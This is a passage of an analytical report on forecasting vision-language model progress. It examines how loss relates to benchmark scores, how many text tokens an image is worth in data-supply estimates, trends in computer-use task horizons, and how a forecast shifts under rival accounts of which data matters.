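The same error in predicted loss changes the predicted score by 0.1, 19 or 3 points, depending on where the model is on the curve. The curve is also flat at the beginning. If every small model scores about 25 percent, their results fit a curve that rises at a loss of 2.0 about as well as one that rises at 1.7. A forecaster can then predict the loss perfectly and still not know when the capability will appear.

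ByteDance Seed expects its straight-line fits to hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't rise forever. The fits also use data from a single model's training run, so they provide little evidence about a larger model.

### How often the second step fails

For language models, the second step, from lower loss to better test results, often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier scaling study. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, scores improved smoothly and nearly linearly after a suitable transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped after a flat stretch, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

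Some of these failures may come from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one collection of tasks and models, which makes it a reason to check each task but a poor estimate of how often forecasts fail in general.

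Changing the training data is a more basic problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes. When the data differs, which training set looks better can depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, one collection gave better scores when they measured loss on web text, but the other gave better scores when they measured it on computer code.

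The dispute over tokens, knowledge and tasks is about changing the training data. A developer who fits a curve from loss to test scores using models trained on ordinary captions can't assume that it also holds for models trained on denser captions or a wider range of tasks. Even if a scaling law correctly predicted the loss for both data mixtures, the models' test scores would still be uncertain.

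### Caption loss and answers about images

A recent experiment shows how misleading caption loss can be. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens of text and captioned images. They fixed the amount of each and varied when the captioned images were introduced. The schedules ranged from mixing them in from the first step to training on all the text first and then only on captioned images.

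The table shows some of the results. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a text, while MME and GQA test whether it can answer questions about images.

| Model | Captions begin | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | At the start | 1.149 | 3.41 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 41.0 |
| 300M | After all the text | 0.990 | 6.31 | 29.4 | 67.7 | 38.7 |
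| 1B | At the start | 0.966 | 3.03 | 48.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| 1B | After most of the text | 0.903 | 3.16 | 45.7 | 70.9 | 41.6 |
| 1B | After all the text | 0.871 | 5.85 | 31.4 | 68.4 | 42.1 |

HellaSwag scores followed text loss closely, but visual scores did not follow caption loss. In the larger model, delaying the captions until the end lowered caption loss by 10 percent, yet MME fell by 2 points and GQA rose by less than 1 point. The larger model with early captions and the smaller one with late captions had nearly the same caption loss, but their MME scores were 3 points apart.

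Increasing model size lowered both losses and generally raised visual scores. Liew and colleagues suggest that answering questions about images requires both language and vision, so improving one at the expense of the other may not help. The visual scores differ little between schedules, and six schedules per model size are too few to rule out a weak relation with caption loss. Still, the results show that caption loss alone is a poor guide to visual scores when the training schedule changes.

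The experiment also required an unusual way of testing because the models had not been trained to follow instructions. When Liew and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions directly, the models drifted between answering "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything. The researchers instead rewrote each possible answer as a statement and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability given the image. Fine-tuning would have taught the models to answer, but it could also have changed the abilities under study. ByteDance Seed added a little instruction data to pretraining, which made evaluations more reliable. A model's score on a visual test can therefore jump because it has learned how to answer, even if its visual ability hasn't changed.

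### Predicting visual scores from text scores

Forecasters can avoid pretraining loss altogether by starting from what the language model can already do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, trained more than 150 vision-language models from 34 language models in seven families, using the same type of vision encoder and the same training data. They fitted the average accuracy on 35 visual benchmarks as

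$$P = A S + (B_0 - B_m S)\ln D + P_0$$

$S$ is a single score that summarises the language model's results on more than 200 text benchmarks, and $D$ is the number of multimodal training tokens in billions. The other symbols are fitted constants. The minus sign means a stronger language model gains less from additional multimodal data.

The average error was 1.3 points. A fit to models with up to 8 billion parameters also predicted the accuracy of two 72-billion-parameter models early in their multimodal training. It was off by 1.9 points for the base model and 0.7 for the version trained to follow instructions. These errors are much smaller than the record for individual language tasks would suggest. Averaging 35 benchmarks smooths out the irregular ones, and $S$ already reflects differences in the text each language model was trained on.

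Text ability mattered far more than the amount of multimodal data over the range tested. With the coefficients for base models, the difference in $S$ between the weakest and strongest models with up to 8 billion parameters accounts for roughly 13 points, while increasing the multimodal data from 12.5 to 50 billion tokens adds about 2. The text score also had the strongest influence in Zhang and colleagues' earlier law.

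The formula is less useful for questions about the image data, because Li and colleagues never varied its content. A better encoder or captions with wider coverage would raise scores without changing $S$ or $D$. The relation also differs between model families, with $A$ ranging from 0.25 for Qwen3 to 0.36 for Llama. Higher scores on some text benchmarks correlated with lower visual accuracy, possibly because developers had tuned their models to those benchmarks. Forecasting the score of a model that does not exist yet also requires forecasting $S$, which adds error.

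### Several capabilities behind one loss

An average over many benchmarks is easier to predict than its parts, but it can hide the skill that a forecaster cares about. In their July study, Wu and colleagues tested models on 23 visual benchmarks during and after training. The table shows results for their largest model, which has 3 billion active parameters, after training on 250 billion text tokens and three amounts of multimodal data.

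| Benchmark | What it tests | 25B multimodal tokens | 50B | 75B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science questions | 56.7 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 52.5 | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 13.9 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| CountBench | Counting objects | 16.7 | 28.3 | 34.1 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 6.2 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| HallusionBench | Illusions and misleading cues | 46.0 | 47.8 | 43.9 |

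Tripling the multimodal data hardly affected the science scores but nearly tripled the score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. A forecaster with only the science results might conclude that more image data is almost useless, while the TextVQA results suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues found a similar split by subject in models without a vision encoder.

The scores also rise at different times. In the run with the most multimodal data, AI2D had reached 48.7 after 125 billion total tokens, while TextVQA was at 13.9, barely above where it began. TextVQA then climbed to 39.7 by 325 billion tokens, and ChartQA was still below 10 at the end of the run. These curves come from one model with one multimodal loss, so no single function of that loss can describe them all.

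In tests by Wu and colleagues, larger models gained more from in-context learning, in which a model sees a few solved examples before the question, with no change to its parameters. The models were given zero, one or three examples, each with its own image. Three examples made no difference to the average score of the smallest model, which had 71 million active parameters, but added 1.80 points at 874 million and 2.43 points at 3 billion.

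Most of the benefit was in spatial reasoning. Averaged over five spatial benchmarks, three examples added 0.4 points to the smallest model's score and 6.1 to the largest model's. On OmniSpatial, one of the five, the smallest model scored 22.1 with three examples and the largest scored 37.0. Without examples, they scored 21.9 and 22.8, so the ordinary test did not detect an ability that the larger model had.

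Examples did not help with text recognition and sometimes made it worse. In the largest model, three examples lowered the TextVQA score from 41.2 to 38.4 and the CountBench score from 34.1 to 23.7. Wu and colleagues suggest that examples clarify the structure of a spatial question but don't improve recognition. Their test setup may also have contributed to the lower scores. To fit several images into the model's limited context, they reduced the maximum number of tokens per image from 1,536 to 512, which could make small print and small objects harder to see. Repeating the test without examples at the lower limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

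### Current scores on hard visual tests

The strongest commercial models are far more capable than these experimental ones. MMMU-Pro consists of university-level questions with images, drawn from 30 subjects. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 88. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.6 percent as of September 2026, slightly above the 88.6 percent that the best human experts scored on the original MMMU.

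Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. The top ten models score within 2.5 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point. These models are on the flat upper part of the S-shaped curve, where even a large reduction in loss would barely raise scores.

VIALS, a test of interpreting scientific images, still separates the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports results for 161 tasks, such as estimating a protein's molecular weight from its position in a gel. Models can run code and use tools to inspect the images, and they get credit for a task only if they answer it correctly in all three attempts. On November 6, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 61.

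Requiring three correct answers strongly affects the ranking. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45 percent all three times, 18 points below Astra. A forecast of the VIALS score would need to specify whether it counts tasks solved at least once or all three times.

### What longer reasoning and tools add

Developers can raise such scores without changing the pretraining data at all. One way is to let the model reason at length before answering, so that it can describe the image, work through intermediate steps and check its conclusion. Vals AI tested several models on MMMU-Pro both with and without extended reasoning:

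| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.5% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.7% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 63.4% | 72.8% |

The gains range from 1 to 9 points. The effect of reasoning may be larger than this, because the prompt asked every model to think step by step, including those with extended reasoning turned off. Models that already score near the top of a test have little left to gain. On Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.9 percent at low reasoning effort and 94.0 at high, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

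Image tools help in a different way. Enlarging an image adds no detail, but it gives the model more tokens in which to represent what is there. The gel image in Artificial Analysis' example is only 412 by 409 pixels. If a model used one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, as Qwen3-VL does, the image would take about 165 tokens. GPT-6 Astra enlarged it fourfold in each direction, which would take about 2,630 tokens at the same rate, and answered correctly after six turns.

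Code can also replace a visual estimate with a measurement, though this doesn't help much if the model measures the wrong thing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 located the reference bands in the same gel by their pixel positions, drew guide lines and calculated the protein's weight from its position between the bands. It reached the same correct answer in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, but got the answer wrong, apparently because it measured from the printed label instead of the faint spot.

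More tool use did not reliably mean better results across the whole test either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 percent to Sol's 59. Every model had access to the tools, so these results show how models use them, but measuring how many points the tools add would require running the same models without them.

Small improvements in accuracy matter most in tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer from screenshots. OpenAI's *A new generation of intelligence* says GPT-6 Astra sets a new frontier in computer and browser use. Suppose such a task takes 50 actions and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each action right 98 percent of the time completes 36 percent of tasks, while one that gets 99 percent right completes 61 percent. The extra percentage point could come from more screenshots in pretraining, from zooming in on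 a button before clicking it, or from longer reasoning about what to click. If the model can also notice and undo its mistakes, it may complete far more tasks without reading the screen more accurately.

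## Published forecasts and the assumptions they make about multimodal data

Forecasters who estimate how much training data remains have to count images and text in one unit, so they must decide how much text an image is equivalent to. Those who extend a trend in compute or test scores can leave data out, but they then assume there will be enough of it for the trend to continue.

### When public text runs out

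*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast when language models would use up the public text written by people. Its 2024 revision put the date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index has about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes about 4 bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the stock of indexed web text at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of this is good enough for training, but repeating the good part can have the same effect as having up to five times as much of it. After both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

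The forecast of demand for training data averaged two projections. One assumed that training sets would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. The other started from expected compute $C$ and assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a training set of $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$ tokens.

Published datasets have kept to the trend so far. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Qwen reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, which is 2.4 times as many. Qwen3's total is about an eighth of the effective stock, but it includes trillions of tokens that other models generated or transcribed, so it overstates how fast Qwen was using up public text.

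### Converting pictures into text tokens

Villalobos and colleagues also asked whether images and video could postpone the date. An earlier study had estimated that a small image carries at least as much information as three text tokens, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two figures, about 30 tokens per image. At that rate, ten years of the world's photographs come to roughly 300 trillion tokens.

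The video estimate counts each second as one image. It puts the total stock at 1,350 trillion tokens, based on the roughly one trillion seconds uploaded each year to YouTube, which accounts for 7 percent of internet traffic. That total implies 10 tokens per second of video, although the stated rate is 30. At 30, the stock would be about 4,000 trillion tokens, eight times the text on the indexed web.

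The discrepancy changes the forecast by less than a year if a visual token is worth as much as a text token, the same share of each is usable, and demand grows 2.4-fold a year. Under these assumptions, images and video postpone exhaustion by 1.7 years at the printed figure and 2.6 years at the corrected one. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that visual data would not prevent a bottleneck, and the correction does not change that conclusion.

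*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, gave visual data a larger role. Its main conversion from images to text tokens relies on an encoder that represents a 256-by-256-pixel image with 32 tokens. Each image token is one of $2^{11}$ codes, whereas a typical text vocabulary has about $2^{16}$ entries. An image token can therefore carry up to 11 bits and a text token up to 16, so the image counts as $32 \times 11/16 = 22$ text tokens.

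Other encoders would have given very different answers. The table applies several rates to the 10 trillion images in Epoch AI's estimate.

| Basis for the conversion | Text tokens per image | Tokens in 10 trillion images |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's lower bound, from information in tiny images | 2 | 20T |
| Epoch AI's central guess, from a compact encoder | 22 | 220T |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 30 | 300T |
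| OpenAI's charge for a 512-pixel-wide image in 2024 | 255 | 2,550T |
| Epoch AI's upper bound, from a less compact encoder | 290 | 2,900T |
| Meta's Chameleon model, 512-pixel-wide image | 1,024 | 10,240T |

The pictures are the same in every row, but a more compact encoder lowers this method's estimate of the world's data supply. The bit count measures how much space the codes take up, which may have little to do with how much a model learns from them.

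The number of images is also doubtful. Both analyses estimate it from the number of photographs people take, about a trillion or more a year. Most of those photographs probably never leave a phone or a private account, and few come with a description. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, the largest such set studied so far, and that is 1 percent of 10 trillion.

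### How much depends on the exchange rate

Epoch AI added 10 trillion seconds of video at the same 22 tokens each. The visual total is then 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion and adds to 500 trillion tokens of text. At this step it treats a visual token, once converted, as worth exactly one text token. The effect of a different value, $w$, is easy to calculate. With 20 tokens per parameter, $C = 6ND$ becomes $C = 0.3D^2$, so the largest compute-optimal training run is

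$$C = 0.3\,(D_{\text{text}} + w\,D_{\text{visual}})^2$$

With $w = 0$, the text alone supports a run of $7.5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOPs. With $w = 1$, the limit is $2.7 \times 10^{29}$, 3.5 times as high. Epoch AI wrote that visual data would allow runs ten times larger, but that increase would require roughly tripling the data stock, and by Epoch's central estimates visual data doesn't quite double it.

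The main forecast was that training runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOPs would be feasible by 2030, with electrical power and chip production as the tightest limits. A run of that size needs about 816 trillion tokens, and text supplies 500 trillion. Data would therefore be a tighter limit than power or chips unless each converted visual token is worth at least 0.72 text tokens.

That condition is hard to meet. When Wu and colleagues blanked out the images in their training data, plain-text loss stayed the same, which suggests that $w$ is close to zero for learning text. No single $w$ makes sense for recognising objects or reading charts, because more text cannot replace pictures of a rare bird. Adding the two stocks gives the number of tokens a developer could process, but it doesn't show which abilities would improve.

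The value of $w$ affects the date of the data limit much less than it affects the size of the run. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow fourfold a year, so raising $w$ from 0 to 1 postpones the limit by only eleven months.

Epoch AI acknowledged great uncertainty and gave a range from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens. Its example of how to reach the top of the range assumes that a stock of 2 quadrillion text tokens and 4 quadrillion visual tokens doubles by 2030, and that developers discard 80 percent of it and train on the rest ten times. The visual tokens would then contribute 16 quadrillion effective tokens, but only 3.2 quadrillion under the limit on repetition that Khandelwal and colleagues found for images.

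Epoch AI also noted in passing that developers could transcribe text from images, audio and video. That remark has held up better than the conversion, and Qwen later did this on a large scale for Qwen3. A transcribed page of print is ordinary text, so it doesn't need to be converted into a text equivalent.

### Epoch AI's later estimate

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that multimodal data might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more. By the formula above, a tenfold increase allows 100 times the compute, which is 3.3 years of growth at the earlier rate of fourfold a year.

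Epoch AI attached a clearer warning to the larger number, calling the equivalence between visual data and text "unclear" and making the forecast depend on visual data bringing "commensurate improvements in valuable AI capabilities". It expected developers to use much more multimodal data in the near term, but was unsure whether this would continue.

It also cited models' weakness at visual questions as a reason to expect more visual training. That evidence is already out of date, because the best models now score about as high as human experts on university-level questions with images. Qwen3.5, trained on "trillions of vision-language tokens", fits the prediction of near-term growth. But trillions of tokens are a small part of a stock that supposedly contains hundreds of trillions or more, so no published model shows how useful most of that data is for training.

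Synthetic data was Epoch AI's second reason to expect enough training data until 2030. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Reinforcement learning needs even less human-made data. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to produce trillions of training tokens for its reasoning model R1. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software. Synthetic captions are harder to check, and a model can't work out what an object looks like if none of its data shows it.

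### Learning images pixel by pixel

*Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that pixel-by-pixel modelling of images will become feasible within five years, with compute rather than data as the limit. The paper's models treat each pixel as a token and predict it from the pixels before it, row by row. They have no vision encoder and need no captions or labels for training.

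The researchers trained 35 models at each of three image sizes, using a collection of 300 million images, and used IsoFLOP profiles to find the best split between parameters and data. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and tested it on ImageNet. To measure generation, they gave the model the top halves of pictures and compared the bottom halves it generated with real images.

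The method predicted a modestly larger run very well. At $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, five times the largest budget in the fit for images 32 pixels wide, they predicted 46.39 percent accuracy on ImageNet and observed 46.41. The forecast itself goes nearly 3,000 times further, to $10^{24}$ FLOPs:

| Image width in pixels | Predicted ImageNet accuracy | Images for best recognition | Images for best completion |
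|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.4% | 28.6 billion | 66.0 billion |
| 32 | 79.0% | 4.1 billion | 16.4 billion |
| 64 | 84.9% | 0.5 billion | 2.1 billion |

At the largest size, the best recognition model would need less than twice as many images as the researchers already had, and the best completion model would need seven times as many. Yan and colleagues see no shortage of data because the web has far more images than that.

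However, ImageNet is a poor test of that claim. It has only 1,000 categories, and Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that increasing a dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs hardly changed ImageNet scores but improved results on tests of cultural diversity. Half a billion images may be enough to recognise dogs but far too few to recognise thousands of uncommon species. The forecast supports the view that data for common visual categories will not run short, but it does not test whether there will be enough data to cover less common knowledge.

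The extrapolated line must also flatten at some point, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. For images 64 pixels wide, predicted accuracy rises by 11.1 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate it would pass 100 percent at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. Yan and colleagues describe their projections as theoretical estimates and warn that scaling could change in much larger models or at higher resolutions.

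Resolution is a serious obstacle because the experiments use one token per pixel. A 64-by-64-pixel image takes 4,096 tokens, whereas Qwen3-VL would use about four. An 896-by-896-pixel photograph would take over 800,000, compared with 784 in Qwen3-VL. Reading small print or operating software requires images of roughly that size, which is far larger than any used in the experiments.

It is also unclear what "feasible" means. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs to train, 20 times the compute in the forecast, so a large developer could already afford the run. But it would be inefficient. Yan and colleagues note that two established methods, MAE and DINO, reach comparable accuracy with about 2,000 and 5,000 times less compute. This inefficiency matters less as budgets grow, but the approach would still need some advantage over encoders for a developer to choose it.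 The five-year period ends around 2030, so the forecast is still unresolved.

The pixel models also show how arbitrary token totals can be. At 4,096 tokens each, 10 trillion images come to 41 quadrillion tokens, 186 times Epoch AI's central estimate for the same images. Each of those tokens is clearly worth less than a text token. For images 32 pixels wide, Yan and colleagues found the best ratio was over 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. They attribute this to how little meaning a single pixel carries.

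### Task length and computer use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its forecasts on the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80 percent reliability were about one-fifth as long but followed a similar trend.

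METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to science questions, mathematics contests, self-driving and other areas. Time horizons in software and reasoning ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR cautions that results for any one benchmark are noisy.

In OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, a model operates ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. About a third of the tasks involve more than one program, according to Epoch AI. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that people completed about 73 percent of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40 percent. These results are consistent with a time horizon of one or two minutes.

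A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If computer use improves at the same rate as software did, it will reach the level software had reached in July 2025 between spring and autumn 2027 with a doubling time of four months, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029 with a doubling time of seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential trends across domains, though at very different absolute levels.

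This projection leaves out where the improvement will come from. Past gains may have come from more screenshots in training, recordings of people's clicks, reinforcement learning in simulated computers, better language models or tools for zooming in. These won't necessarily keep growing together. A single new source can also produce a jump, as screenshot tasks did for the model Wiedmann and colleagues trained.

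Models' low starting point on computer use does not prove that they lacked visual data. In 2025, their time horizons for questions about videos, which also require interpreting images, were close to those for software. Computer use adds precise clicking and long chains of actions in which one error can ruin the result. If those are the main difficulty, better recovery from mistakes would help more than additional captioned photographs.

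OSWorld's tasks are too short to test whether the projection is right. From one to two and a half minutes in July 2025, the horizon would have grown by now to 18 to 46 minutes with a four-month doubling time, or 5 to 13 minutes with a seven-month one. Both forecasts imply a high score, since the median task takes people under two minutes. Distinguishing between them requires visual tasks that take people half an hour or more.

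Recent models have improved faster than the original seven-month doubling time predicted. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for newer models. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the older trend. The update mainly covers software tasks, so it doesn't show that progress in visual computer use sped up by the same amount.

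### What has driven recent progress

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, neither of which a trend line could have revealed in advance.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining loss, or only at the stock of pretraining data, would have missed this gain.

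In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss data. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs to train. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

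This weakens the data forecasts' estimates of demand. Epoch AI's 2024 trend, fourfold annual growth from $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, implies $8 \times 10^{26}$ by 2026. By the formula that Villalobos and colleagues used, training with $10^{26}$ FLOPs requires only 18 trillion tokens. Developers often use more tokens per parameter than the formula assumes, but even five times as many raises the total only to 41 trillion. If other developers' models are similar, public text will last longer than the forecast implied, and developers will have less reason to use images to replace missing text. They would then add images mainly to train models on the visual world.

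OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

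The cause of the steep part of the curve is in dispute. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied its accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. If so, the steep part is largely a one-time catch-up, and extending it would make forecasts too optimistic. A lasting acceleration in research would instead justify a steeper trend. A few models released within a year are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

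The jump in loss also doesn't appear in broader measures of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a better pretraining loss might gain less from reasoning at length, which would hide part of its advantage.

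The larger gap for vision-language forecasts is that OpenAI's test data came from its own codebase, so the curve shows only how well its models predict code. Their loss on captions, charts or screenshots may have fallen at the same rate, more slowly or not at all. Measuring the same 13 models' loss on held-out images with text would show whether the acceleration extends to vision.

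## A worked forecast under rival accounts of what data matters

Forecasters of vision-language progress have to assume which property of image-text data lowers loss. The small model below is the author's own illustration of how much a forecast depends on that assumption, since no one has fitted loss to the number of concepts or tasks in a training set.

### Quadrupling the multimodal tokens

The illustration takes the data penalty $B/D^{\beta}$ from the text law and replaces the number of tokens $D$ with a general quantity $X$:

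$$\text{data term} = \frac{B}{X^{0.34}}$$

$X$ can be the number of multimodal tokens, the knowledge coverage of the corpus or its supervision variety. The exponent, 0.34, is the one Shukor and colleagues found for tokens in native multimodal models. If $X$ grows by a factor $g$, the term falls by a fraction $1 - g^{-0.34}$, whatever the value of the coefficient $B$.

Suppose a developer quadruples its multimodal tokens. Most new web images show familiar subjects, so assume coverage grows only by a factor of 1.5. The developer adds no new kinds of task, so supervision variety stays the same.

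| What $X$ measures | Growth in $X$ | Calculation | Fall in the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, all fresh | 4 | $1 - 4^{-0.34} = 1 - 0.624$ | 38% |
| Tokens, one corpus seen four times | 1.95 | $1 - 1.95^{-0.34} = 1 - 0.797$ | 20% |
| Knowledge coverage | 1.5 | $1 - 1.5^{-0.34} = 1 - 0.871$ | 13% |
| Supervision variety | 1 | $1 - 1^{-0.34} = 1 - 1$ | 0% |

The second row uses the repetition formula of Khandelwal and colleagues, under which four passes over the same images count as 1.95 passes over fresh images. Repeating a corpus adds no new concepts, so the fall under the coverage account is also zero here.

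These percentages apply only to the data term of the loss. If that term were 0.1 in a total loss of 2, a 38 percent cut would lower the total by 1.9 percent and a 13 percent cut would lower it by 0.6 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues saw the loss vary by almost 0.3 percent when they changed only the random seed, so a single run might not distinguish between coverage and supervision variety.

The accounts also disagree about the effect of making captions richer while keeping the number of tokens fixed. Suppose the new captions raise knowledge density by 45 percent, as the pair captions of Zou and colleagues did. The term then falls by $1 - 1.45^{-0.34}$, or 12 percent, if knowledge matters, but does not fall if only tokens or tasks matter.

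This calculation treats density as a stand-in for coverage, which is generous because denser captions may add no new concepts to the corpus.

### Weighting the accounts

A forecaster who thinks the three accounts equally likely and expects all the tokens to be fresh would predict an average fall of $(38 + 13 + 0)/3$, or 17 percent. The table shows how other weights change this average. The spread is the standard deviation of the three possible outcomes, and the last column gives the average recalculated with an exponent of 0.51.

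| Weight on tokens | Weight on coverage | Weight on variety | Average fall | Spread, in points | Average fall with 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 17% | 16 | 23% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 16 | 34% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 15% | 12 | 21% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 15 | 14% |

Even with 60 percent of the weight on one account, the spread is 12 to 16 points. With equal weights, the average is 7 percent if the developer repeats one corpus four times and 4 percent if it enriches its captions instead of adding tokens.

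Averaging assumes that one account is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. But all three quantities might matter equally. One way to represent this is to let $X$ be their geometric mean, which grows by a factor of $(4 \times 1.5 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or 1.82. The term then falls by 18 percent, almost the same as the average of the separate accounts. However, this version gives a single forecast of 18 percent, while forecasts under the separate accounts range from no improvement to 38 percent.

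### The exponent matters less than the driver

With Khandelwal and colleagues' exponent of 0.51 for vision data, quadrupling fresh tokens cuts the data term by 51 percent, and training on one corpus four times cuts it by 29 percent. The cut is 19 percent if coverage grows by a factor of 1.5 and 17 percent if captions become 45 percent richer. It is still zero if only supervision variety matters.

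Changing the exponent from 0.34 to 0.51 raises the equal-weight average by 6 points, while changing the account of what data matters can move the forecast by 38 points with the lower exponent and 51 with the higher. If the two exponents are equally likely and so are the three accounts, the choice of account explains about 95 percent of the variance in the forecast.

The larger exponent has the same effect as raising the growth factor to the power 1.5, so a forecaster who uses it wrongly treats a fourfold increase in data as an eightfold one. Choosing the wrong driver may lead the forecaster to predict large gains from data that adds nothing useful.

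This comparison probably overstates the uncertainty about the exponent for models that produce only text, because the 0.51 comes from a loss computed on image codes as well as text. The uncertainty within each fit is smaller. When Khandelwal and colleagues left out one model size at a time, the vision exponent averaged 0.574 with a standard deviation of 0.047. Shukor and colleagues' exponent had a standard deviation of 0.03, and a change of that size moves the 38 percent result by two or three points.

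The 95 percent figure also depends on the assumed growth factors. If the new data quadrupled coverage and supervision variety as well as tokens, all three accounts would predict the same fall, and its size would depend only on the exponent. An experiment can distinguish the accounts only if it increases the three quantities by different factors.

Suppose the developer trains on the new data and measures a fall of 15 percent, with a standard error of 10 points. Bayes' rule multiplies each account's weight $w_i$ by the probability of that result if the account were true. With normally distributed errors,

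$$w_i' \propto w_i \exp\left(-\frac{(15-f_i)^2}{2 \times 10^2}\right)$$

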